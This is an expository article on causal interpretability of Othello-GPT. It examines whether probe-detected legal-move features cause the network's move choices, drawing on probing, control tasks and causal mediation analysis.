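# Does a Feature That Predicts Legal Moves Cause the Move Choice? Causal Tests on Game-Playing Networks

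## Which models raise the question, and what counts as a feature and a move choice?

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain a neural network's output by examining the quantities the network computes to produce it. Board games are a convenient test case because their rules are short and a simple program can determine which moves are legal in any position. In the early 2020s, researchers began training networks of the kind used in language models solely on written records of games. Inside these networks they found quantities, which they call features, that indicate which moves are legal. A further question is whether such a feature causes the network's next move or is only correlated with it.

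Most of the work is on Othello, and much of it is on a single network, Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Emergent World Representations*.

### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, a player must place the new disc on an empty square where it and another disc of the same colour bracket an unbroken vertical, horizontal or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs. The player then flips every bracketed disc. A player who has no such square forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

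The new disc needs only one such line, but it may have several. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* give C4 as one of Black's four possible first moves and C5 as one of White's replies. After those two moves Black holds C4, D4 and E4, and White holds the three squares beside them, C5, D5 and E5. Black now has five legal moves: B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6. B6 is legal because of one diagonal, on which the new disc and D4 bracket C5. C6 is legal twice over, since it brackets C5 along the column and D5 along a diagonal, and if either line were missing C6 would still be legal. (Li and colleagues label the board in mirror image, so square names do not always match from one source to the next.)

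The legal moves depend only on the discs on the board and whose turn it is. A written record, though, lists only the squares the players chose. Discs can change colour many times in a game, so anyone reconstructing the board from the record has to work through the flips.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a very small transformer (the standard architecture of language models), with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the 64 squares less the central four). It takes the list of moves so far as input and outputs a score for each of the 60 possible next moves. Li and colleagues did not give the network the board, the colours or the rules. The vector for each square started out random, so the network began without even the information that C4 is next to B4.

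Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games from human championships. They then measured how often the network's highest-ranked move was illegal in games held out of training. The error rate was 0.01% for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network of the same design. To check that the synthetic version had not simply memorised games, they chose one of the four possible openings, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of the game tree), and trained again. The error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

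Later measurements on the synthetic version are slightly less favourable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran it on 1,000 random games and found that its top move was legal in 99.94% of positions. This fell to 98.67% after a forfeited turn, which is unsurprising because the record does not mark forfeits and the same colour moves twice in a row. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, let the network play 1,000 games against itself, drawing each move at random according to its probabilities instead of taking the top one. Every move was legal in 885 of the games, which works out at roughly one illegal move in 500, so the network gives a little probability to illegal squares.

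Random training games have a consequence that matters for everything that follows. In the synthetic data, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the player picks uniformly among the valid moves. Training penalises the network, at each position, by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the move that came next. If there are $K$ legal moves, each comes next in a fraction $1/K$ of cases, and the average penalty is

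$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m\ \text{legal}} \log q_m,$$

where $q_m$ is the probability the network gives to move $m$. The probabilities must add up to 1, and under that constraint the average is lowest when every legal move gets exactly $1/K$ and every illegal move gets nothing. In the position above, with five legal moves, the best output is 20% on each, for an average penalty of 1.609. A network that put 30% on C6 and split the rest evenly among the other four would pay 1.635. The ideal output therefore shows no preference, and it also gives C6, with two lines behind it, no more than B6, with one.

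"Move choice" covers both the probability distribution over next moves and the move drawn from it. In the synthetic Othello-GPT, the distribution is more informative than the top move, which is nearly arbitrary when, for example, five moves are almost equally likely. For this reason, Li and colleagues' later experiments compared the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves with the $N$ legal moves and counted the false positives and false negatives. The championship version is different because experts play to win, which makes some legal moves likelier than others.

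Chess networks raise the same question. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess move sequences. Li and colleagues recount that the models predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the board. Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine what form the tracking took inside the network. Othello became the more common testbed because its rules and board states are simpler, but its game tree is still far too large to memorise. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) still uses this design, training 8-layer networks with the same 512-dimensional vectors on variants of the game, some on one variant and some on a mixture.

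### From the residual stream to the move

At each position in the move list, Othello-GPT maintains a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. It begins as the vector for the move at that position. Every layer then adds to it twice. The attention heads add information drawn from the current and earlier positions, and after them a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds something it computes from the current position alone. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, slightly simplified, with $x^l$ for the stream entering layer $l$:

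$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h \text{Att}^l_h(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream at any layer is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can calculate how much each component contributed.

The MLP in each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers and passes it through a function that outputs a value near zero for strongly negative inputs. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed vector that is added to the stream. Researchers can describe a neuron by the patterns that make it fire and by the vector it adds. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons that fire when a particular square becomes legal along a particular diagonal.

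After the last layer, a final linear map turns the stream into 60 raw scores called logits, one per move. The softmax function converts these into probabilities:

$$q_m = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

with $z_m$ the logit of move $m$. Only the differences between logits matter, and because of the exponential, modest differences go a long way. Suppose the five legal moves above all had the same logit and the other 55 moves had logits lower by 10. The 55 illegal moves would then share about 0.05% of the probability between them.

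### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is anything inside the network whose value varies with something a person can name, such as "D5 holds an opposing disc" or "C6 is legal". It may be a single neuron or a direction in the residual stream. A direction is a fixed set of 512 weights, and its value is the weighted sum of the stream's 512 numbers. Directions are useful because a network can store more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. As a result, one neuron often takes part in several unrelated features.

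This definition is deliberately weak. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a stricter standard from recent philosophical work, under which an internal state counts as a representation of something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour. Including that condition in the definition of "feature" would assume the causal role that the experiments are meant to test.

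Researchers mainly use two tools to look for features. The first is a probe, a classifier that they train on the network's activations to predict some property. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes $\text{softmax}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $W$ contains one learned weight vector for each possible answer. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player to move, or holding an opponent's disc, and the probes were almost always right. Each weight vector is a direction, and so a candidate feature. The probe is not part of the network, and the network does not use its output.

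Probes can also test for legality directly. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream to separate legal moves from illegal ones and to identify which rule an illegal move breaks. These probes classify a move already in the input, which is not quite the same as listing the legal moves available. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to future work.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need the researcher to name a property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

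$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction and nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any given input. The SAEs that Cao and colleagues compared have 8,192 units for the 512 numbers of the stream, with something like 200 active at a time. The researcher afterwards looks at the inputs that activate a unit and tries to put a name to it. Beckmann and Queloz note that it is still disputed whether SAE units correspond to features the network uses or are partly artefacts of the method.

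### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher has found a feature whose value is high when C6 is legal and low when it is not. At least three different things could be meant by calling it a "legal-move feature" for C6:

- The feature predicts legality. From its value one can tell whether C6 is legal.
- The feature predicts the output. From its value one can tell whether the network will put substantial probability on C6.
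- The feature causes the output. If one set it to another value during a run and let the rest of the computation proceed, the probability on C6 would change.

Predicting legality is different in principle from predicting the output, since legality depends on the rules of Othello and not on the network. But the two are very hard to tell apart in a network that almost always plays legal moves. When there are $K$ legal moves, the synthetic Othello-GPT gives each a probability close to $1/K$ and gives the others close to zero, so anything that indicates that C6 is legal also indicates that the network will give it a sizeable probability. In Garg's count, the network's top move was illegal in only 34 of 58,992 positions, which gives an idea of how little evidence could separate the two.

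A program that replays the game and lists the legal moves would predict Othello-GPT's output extremely well, but it has no influence on the network. A feature inside the network could likewise track legality accurately and have little or no effect on the logits. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that training produces features for Othello squares that do not affect which moves are legal, although these features' direct contribution to learning the next move is indistinguishable from zero. A1 is such a square in the example position, since Black would have the same five moves with a disc on it.

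In other networks, a move's legality is less closely tied to the probability the network gives it. The championship version also favours some legal moves over others, so a feature could track the legality of C6 perfectly and still be a poor guide to the probability on C6. The untrained network is the extreme case. Li and colleagues found that probes recover part of the board even from its random activations, yet its top move is nearly always illegal.

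## Why does predicting the legal moves not show that a feature causes the choice?

Suppose a probe on Othello-GPT's residual stream outputs, with perfect accuracy, whether C6 is legal. The natural explanation is that the network computes the board from the moves so far, computes from the board that C6 is legal, and raises the logit of C6 as a result. As a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this is

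moves so far → board features → legality feature → move choice.

The probe's accuracy does not depend on the last arrow. At least four other graphs allow the same accuracy without it:

- The probe does the computing. Inside the network there is only moves so far → board features → move choice, and the researcher has added board features → probe's answer. Legality exists nowhere but in the probe, which combines the discs into an answer itself.
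- The feature and the move share a common cause: legality feature ← board features → move choice. The network does compute legality, but it arrives at the move by another path. The two vary together because both depend on the same discs.
- Nothing downstream reads the feature. The path runs board features → legality feature and stops there. The board still drives the move, so this is a common-cause graph in which the feature has no effects at all.
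- The network keeps the feature for later moves: legality feature → later move choice, with no arrow to the present one. Attention heads at later positions can copy information from this one, and they might have a use for it. The lines that make C6 legal are also the lines whose discs flip if someone plays there.

Othello-GPT almost always plays legal moves, so a researcher who only records activations and outputs will see much the same data whichever of these graphs is correct.

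### A feature and its exact copy

A small invented network makes the difficulty concrete. Let $\ell$ be 1 when C6 is legal and 0 when it is not. Some layer writes $\ell$ into the residual stream twice, along two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, so that the stream is

$$x = \ell u + \ell v + r,$$

where $r$ holds everything else and is perpendicular to both. The final linear map uses only one copy, $z_{C6} = 10\,(u \cdot x)$, and no other component uses $v$.

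Both $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x$ equal $\ell$ on every input, so a probe along either direction always predicts $\ell$ correctly. In the previous section's position with five legal moves, if the other legal moves have a logit of 10 and the illegal ones 0, C6 has a probability of 20%. Subtracting the $u$ copy from the stream lowers the logit of C6 to 0 and its probability to about 0.001%, and the other four legal moves rise to 25% each. Subtracting the $v$ copy changes none of the 60 probabilities.

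More games would not help identify the right copy, because the two copies agree on all of them. A probe trained on the whole stream would not identify it either. If the probe puts weight $a$ on $u$ and $b$ on $v$, its score is $(a+b)\,\ell$, which depends only on the sum of the weights. Researchers usually penalise large weights, and for a given sum the penalty is smallest when $a = b$. The probe's direction then lies halfway between the direction that affects the move choice and the one that does not.

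Exact copies are an idealisation, but ordinary networks can carry information that no later layer uses. Components only add to the residual stream, so what one writes stays there until another writes its negative.

### How much of the answer comes from the probe?

The early work on Othello-GPT probed for the state of the board rather than for legality, and it shows how hard it can be to separate what the probe computes from what the network represents. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and two-layer probes, whose hidden layer lets them compute nonlinear functions. Nanda and colleagues later kept the linear probe but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player to move.

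| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, synthetic network | Error, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 26.7–28.9% |
| Two-layer (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 63–66% |

A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. The untrained network does much better than that in Li and colleagues' measurements, which they found unsurprising, since even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The comparison that counts is between the trained and the untrained network. For linear probes the gap was small, and Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board in the network did not have a simple linear form. (The 63–66% in the last row is hard to interpret. It is worse than the constant answer, so it probably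 does not measure the same thing as the other two baselines.)

The recoding overturned that conclusion. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the earliest layer and up to 99.6% in later layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for the same relabelling, 90.8% rising to 99.5%, and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. Much of the board must therefore follow from something one layer can compute, perhaps little more than who placed a disc on each square.

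The older labels seem to have failed because the linear probes found the empty squares but learned little about colour. Empty squares are easy to identify because the input lists the squares that players have used. Nanda and colleagues' probes separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention heads. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on half of the occupied 47%, or about 23.5% of squares. Li and colleagues' linear probes did little better, with errors on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. That is an exclusive-or, which no linear classifier can compute from its two inputs.

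A two-layer probe can compute a square's colour from what the network represents, so the 1.7% result is at least partly the probe's own work. The network represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", and the probe presumably combines these with whose turn it is to produce "black" and "white". Nanda and colleagues warn in an appendix that a sufficiently expressive probe may compute or memorise a property instead of extracting it. Here the property was one step from what the network represented, so the mistake did little harm. But the same reasoning applies to legality, which is a more complicated function of the board than colour is. A flexible probe could apply the rules of Othello to a well-represented board and find "C6 is legal" in a network that never computes it.

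### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure what a probe can do unaided. They worked with ELMo, a language model of 2018, and with the task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they drew a random label for each distinct word and gave that label to every occurrence of the word. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The measure is

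$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe could learn nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. With only 10 hidden units, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

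*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to control tasks. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best model for the control only memorises labels, and the control bears little resemblance to the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, would rank it as the least selective in the comparison, but the other tests in the same paper ranked it the most selective. The suspect assumption is that the representation cannot help with random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats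 high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

A good control depends on what the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states taken from a language model's written reasoning, where the likely shortcut is a state's position in the reasoning. One of its controls therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The probes beat the shuffled control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. In Othello the obvious shortcut is the move number, which determines roughly how full the board is. A matching control would shuffle the labels "C6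 is legal" and "C6 is not legal" among games at the same move number.

All of this applies only when the probe itself does the computing. In the invented network above, probes along $u$ and $v$ would have the same selectivity.

### Information the task does not need

Networks do carry information that does not affect their output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, where tense might have been useful.

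Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors, which another model had already learned from ordinary text. With random initial vectors, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above guessing and about equal.

Ravichander and colleagues also tested a synthetic version, whose clean data are closer to Othello's. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random place after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of it, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation. The researchers argue from this evidence that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one.

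The order in which results appear across the layers of Othello-GPT gives a different kind of evidence. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final linear map to the stream after each layer, as if the computation ended there. They found the earliest layer at which the $N$ top-ranked moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones, and the earliest layer at which their probes had all 64 squares right. If the network always worked out the moves from the full board, the board would come first. From about move 30 onwards, the moves sometimes came first, and more often towards the end of the game. The pattern held when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, and when they required only the squares that make each legal move playable to be right.

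In such positions, the complete board that a probe finds at a late layer cannot have produced the set of moves, because that set was already present at an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal, and that the network may afterward use the board to refine its answer. The probes also become less accurate in the endgame, so part of the effect may be measurement error. Even in the endgame, editing the board features changes the predicted moves, as a later section describes.

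### Probes for legality itself

The probes of Cao and colleagues target legality directly, on the stream after layer 5. Their data are unusually well controlled. From 800 games they took positions with the move actually played and substituted illegal moves for it, keeping all earlier moves the same. The legal and illegal versions thus differ in one token, and neither the move number nor the history can give the answer away. They distinguished three kinds of violation:

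- a disc on an occupied square;
- a disc on an empty square that brackets no opposing discs;
- a move that would be legal only for the other player, which is a special case of failing to bracket.

A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves in unseen games with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which had to choose between "legal" and the three violations, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on occupied squares. Occupancy is the easiest fact to extract before a move, but once the disc is down, the square is occupied whether or not it was empty before.

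Cao and colleagues also compared the directions that the probes learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between "legal" and "illegal" was −0.83, while random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.035 in absolute value. The −0.83 is less informative than it appears, because any two-way linear probe of this type makes "legal" and "illegal" opposite ends of one axis. Cao and colleagues took "illegal" from the two-way probe and "legal" from the four-way probe, so the figure measures how well two separately trained probes agree. The similarities among the three kinds of violation were all negative, partly because Cao and colleagues subtract the average from the four directions before comparing them, and vectors that sum to zero must on average point away from each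 other.

The more serious obstacle to a causal reading is the order of events. Since the probes classify a move already in the input, the network's output at that position is a distribution over the next move. A feature there might influence the reply, but it cannot have influenced the choice of the move it classifies, which in the illegal cases was the researchers' own:

choice of move $t$ → legality feature at $t$ → (perhaps) choice of move $t+1$.

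Their other detector needs no labels. With $z_t$ for the layer-5 stream at move $t$, they compute the length of the step from one move to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

and compare it with the usual length at that move number in legal games. Steps tend to be shorter than usual once an illegal move has entered the game. The score for move $t$ is the contrast between four steps starting at $t$ and the four before it. It distinguished illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, which rose to 0.76 for moves that bracket nothing and fell to 0.60 for occupied squares. When they measured the steps in the activations of sparse autoencoder units instead, the best of eight types of autoencoder reached about 0.75. Scoring legal moves against other legal moves from the same games gave values close to 0.5, as it should.

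The score is well above chance and well below what the supervised probe achieved. It cannot cause anything at move $t$, because it includes activations from the next three moves. Cao and colleagues took those later moves from the original game, where they were legal, but they may not fit the board that the illegal move leaves behind. Part of the signal could come from this mismatch. Cao and colleagues describe the relation as a correlation. They leave for future work an experiment that would push the activations towards each type of violation and check whether the network's moves change accordingly.

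### Why training keeps features that the next move does not need

It may seem strange that a network trained only to predict the next move should spend capacity on anything else. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* explains this through the gradient, the signal that tells the training procedure how to adjust each weight to reduce the prediction error. For a given layer and position $i$, the gradient splits exactly into three parts,

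$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

The direct part comes from the effect of the stream at position $i$ on the next prediction. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions, whose attention heads draw on position $i$. The shared part arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, and it does not pass through the stream at position $i$. If a circuit is useful at move 40, training strengthens it, and it also runs at move 10. Pre-caching can thus produce features that the network stores for later predictions, and circuit sharing can produce features that no later computation uses.

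In a toy task, the first ten tokens of each sequence were random, and each later token was one that had most often followed the letter A. To solve the task, a network must mark which tokens come right after an A, although the mark does not help it predict the random tokens. The network could not learn the task when the researchers blocked the pre-cached gradient. A probe for the mark did worst when they blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing. They blocked circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves of the sequence.

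They then trained a 6-layer network on random Othello games. They called a disc useful at a given moment if flipping its colour would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. A useless disc may become the far end of a line several moves later. Linear probes recovered useless discs less accurately than useful ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. To find out why, they repeated the training run and added up how much each part of the gradient had pushed the network towards representing the discs. The 95% intervals, in arbitrary units, were:

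| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For useless discs, circuit sharing seems to contribute most and pre-caching less. The evidence is thin because it comes from one training run of a small network and covers only the 16 central squares. These discs are also useless only in terms of the rules, and the finished network might still use them somewhere in its computation.

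How much pre-caching happens outside of games is uncertain. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) introduced the term and contrasted it with a "breadcrumbs" hypothesis that the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. To compare the two, the researchers trained language models with the gradient between positions blocked and measured how much performance fell. It fell only slightly for small models such as GPT-2, which favours breadcrumbs, but pre-caching became more important as models grew.

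The work on seemingly useless features also includes a way to distinguish features that the network keeps for later predictions, which is called pre-caching, from those that mainly affect the next one. The method removes a feature at one position and divides the total change in later predictions by the change in the next one. A high ratio indicates pre-caching, and a low one indicates that the feature serves the next prediction. The researchers applied this to 16,384 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a Google language model, at the positions where each feature was most active. The ratio cannot identify a feature that the network never uses, since removing it changes no prediction. The researchers excluded the 1,819 features, about one in nine, whose removal had almost no effect on any of the following predictions.

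## What would it mean for a feature to cause a move choice?

The causal graphs in the previous section all fit the same recordings of activations and moves, but they imply different results if someone changes the legality feature in the middle of a run and lets the network finish the computation. Under the interventionist account of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed, X causes Y if some intervention on X, with the other routes to Y kept fixed, would change Y. Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives a full statement of the account. Some earlier theories of the same family relied on the free actions of an agent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that the idea of an intervention works better.

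Neural networks suit this account unusually well. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the input tokens as variables whose values come from outside the network, and every activation and output as a variable that the network computes from others by a known equation. An intervention replaces one of those equations with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. Attention heads take input only from the current and earlier positions, so an activation can't affect one at an earlier position.

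Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition formally, following Woodward. Let $F_Y$ be the equation that computes $Y$. Then $Y$ depends on $X$ if there are a setting $z$ of all the other variables and two values $x$ and $x'$ such that

$$F_Y(x, z) \neq F_Y(x', z).$$

The legality feature is a cause of the move choice if changing it changes the logit of C6 under at least one setting of the other variables. If the feature and the move choice only share a common cause, changing the feature doesn't change the logit under any setting, so the feature is not a cause.

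The easiest experiment, changing the record of moves, does not keep the other routes fixed. If White answers Black's C4 with C3 instead of C5, C6 becomes illegal for Black. But B6, D6 and F6 also become illegal, C2, D3 and F5 become legal, and only E6 is legal in both positions. Any of these differences could cause a change in the network's output. By contrast, setting the feature directly changes that feature and what depends on it.

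### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a given intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the mediator is the feature, between the record of moves and the output. Let $x$ be the record C4, C3 and $x'$ the record C4, C5. Write $M(x)$ for the value the feature takes on record $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ for the logit of C6 when the network runs on $x$ with the feature forced to $m$. The standard definitions, which go back to Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), are

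$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)),\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x)),\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x)).
\end{aligned}$$

To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the record but holds the feature at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the record the same and gives the feature the value it would have had on the other record. The invented network in the previous section stores the legality of C6 in two copies, $u$ and $v$, and uses only $u$. The total effect there is 10. The direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 10 for $u$, while the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is 0 for $v$.

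*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to gender bias in language models. In one example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and with "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it has on "man".

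Pearl noted that researchers cannot in general estimate the natural direct effect from empirical data. One reason is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues point out that networks avoid this problem because researchers can rerun them on the same input under any intervention.

Reports of ablation often use the same words in a second way. *The Hydra Effect* intervenes on a component of the network, so the component is the cause rather than the mediator. Its total effect includes every change that follows in later layers, and its direct effect includes only what travels straight from the component to the output.

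### Four things "causes" can mean

A feature is necessary for a move if removing the feature removes the move, and sufficient if adding it to a position that lacked it produces the move. Necessity and sufficiency need different experiments, and a feature can pass one and fail the other. For example, "C5 holds an opposing disc" is necessary for C6 to be legal along the column, but it is not sufficient, because Black also needs the disc on C4.

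A causal claim may also be about one position or about positions in general. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls these actual causality ("the faulty brakes caused this accident") and type causality ("smoking causes lung cancer"). Geiger and colleagues' condition concerns type causality, because it requires only that the feature make a difference under some setting of the other variables, so a feature can satisfy it and still make no difference in the current position.

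A feature can raise a move's probability in a given run without changing which move the network plays. One exact way to sample a move from the softmax probabilities is to add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and play the move with the highest sum. In the example position, C6 is one of five legal moves with a logit of 10, and the network plays it in about one run in five. Suppose a researcher removes the legality feature for C6, which lowers C6's logit to 0, and keeps the random numbers the same. In the runs where the network would have played C6, it now plays the move with the second-highest sum. In the other runs, the probability of C6 falls just as far, but the network plays the same move as before.

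Finally, whether a feature explains a move choice depends on which alternative the move is compared with. Legality accounts well for the choice of C6 over A1, which is illegal. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference of their logits, $z_{C6} - z_{A1} = 10$, which falls to 0 when the feature is removed. C6 and B6 already have equal logits, because B6 has its own legality feature with the same value, so if the network played C6 instead of B6, the choice between them was random.

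However, if C6 had been illegal, the network might well have played B6, so in one sense the legality of C6 did make the difference between them. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses a version of Halpern's definition in which $X = x$ rather than $x'$ causes one outcome rather than another. Under this definition, the feature can be a cause of C6 rather than B6 when the cause is "C6 legal rather than illegal". But someone who asks why the network picked C6 from among the legal moves already assumes that both were legal, so the legality of C6 doesn't answer the question. In the championship version of Othello-GPT, where legal moves have unequal logits, part of the answer would be features that track something other than legality.

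### A move with two lines behind it

In the example position C6 is legal along two lines, the column and a diagonal. Suppose that the network has a feature for each line, $c$ for the column and $d$ for the diagonal, each equal to 1 when its line is there and 0 when it is not, and that

$$z_{C6} = 10 \cdot \max(c, d).$$

Training favours something like this, because the ideal output gives all legal moves the same probability. Removing $c$ or $d$ alone leaves the logit at 10, but removing both lowers it to 0.

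Under the simple counterfactual account, known in law as the but-for test, A causes B if B would not have happened without A. By that test, neither line feature causes the network to give C6 20%, although nothing else supports the move. This is a case of overdetermination, a term that *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as standardly covering causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

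The mediation formulas have the same problem. With $c$ as the mediator and the same records C4, C3 and C4, C5, the total effect on the logit of C6 is 10. The natural direct effect is also 10, because the diagonal alone is enough to raise the logit by that amount. The natural indirect effect is 10 as well, because installing $c$ in the position where C6 was illegal is also enough. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to 20, twice the total effect.

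*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that with the indirect effect as Vig and colleagues define it, the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to sum to the total effect only in linear models. It measures the indirect effect on the new record instead, as $Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x', M(x))$, which makes the sum always exact. For $c$ this indirect effect is 0, so all 10 points are attributed to other routes. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) keeps the earlier indirect effect and changes the direct one to $Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x'))$. The sum is again exact, but now all 10 points are attributed to $c$. The first version tests whether $c$ is necessary where both lines are present, and the second tests whether it is sufficient where neither is.

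Such interactions can be small in practice. Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the total effect of gender in GPT-2 was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The sum of the effects of intervening on each attention head separately differed from the effect of intervening on all heads together by 0.7% to 11.3%. Interactions are more likely to be large for legality in Othello, because the rule contains an "or".

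Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause was made for cases where the but-for test fails. In Halpern's version of 2015, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ under three conditions:

- $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- There are a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$, such that $\varphi$ would not have happened with $X$ set to $x'$ and $W$ held at $w$. In symbols, $[X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
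- No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

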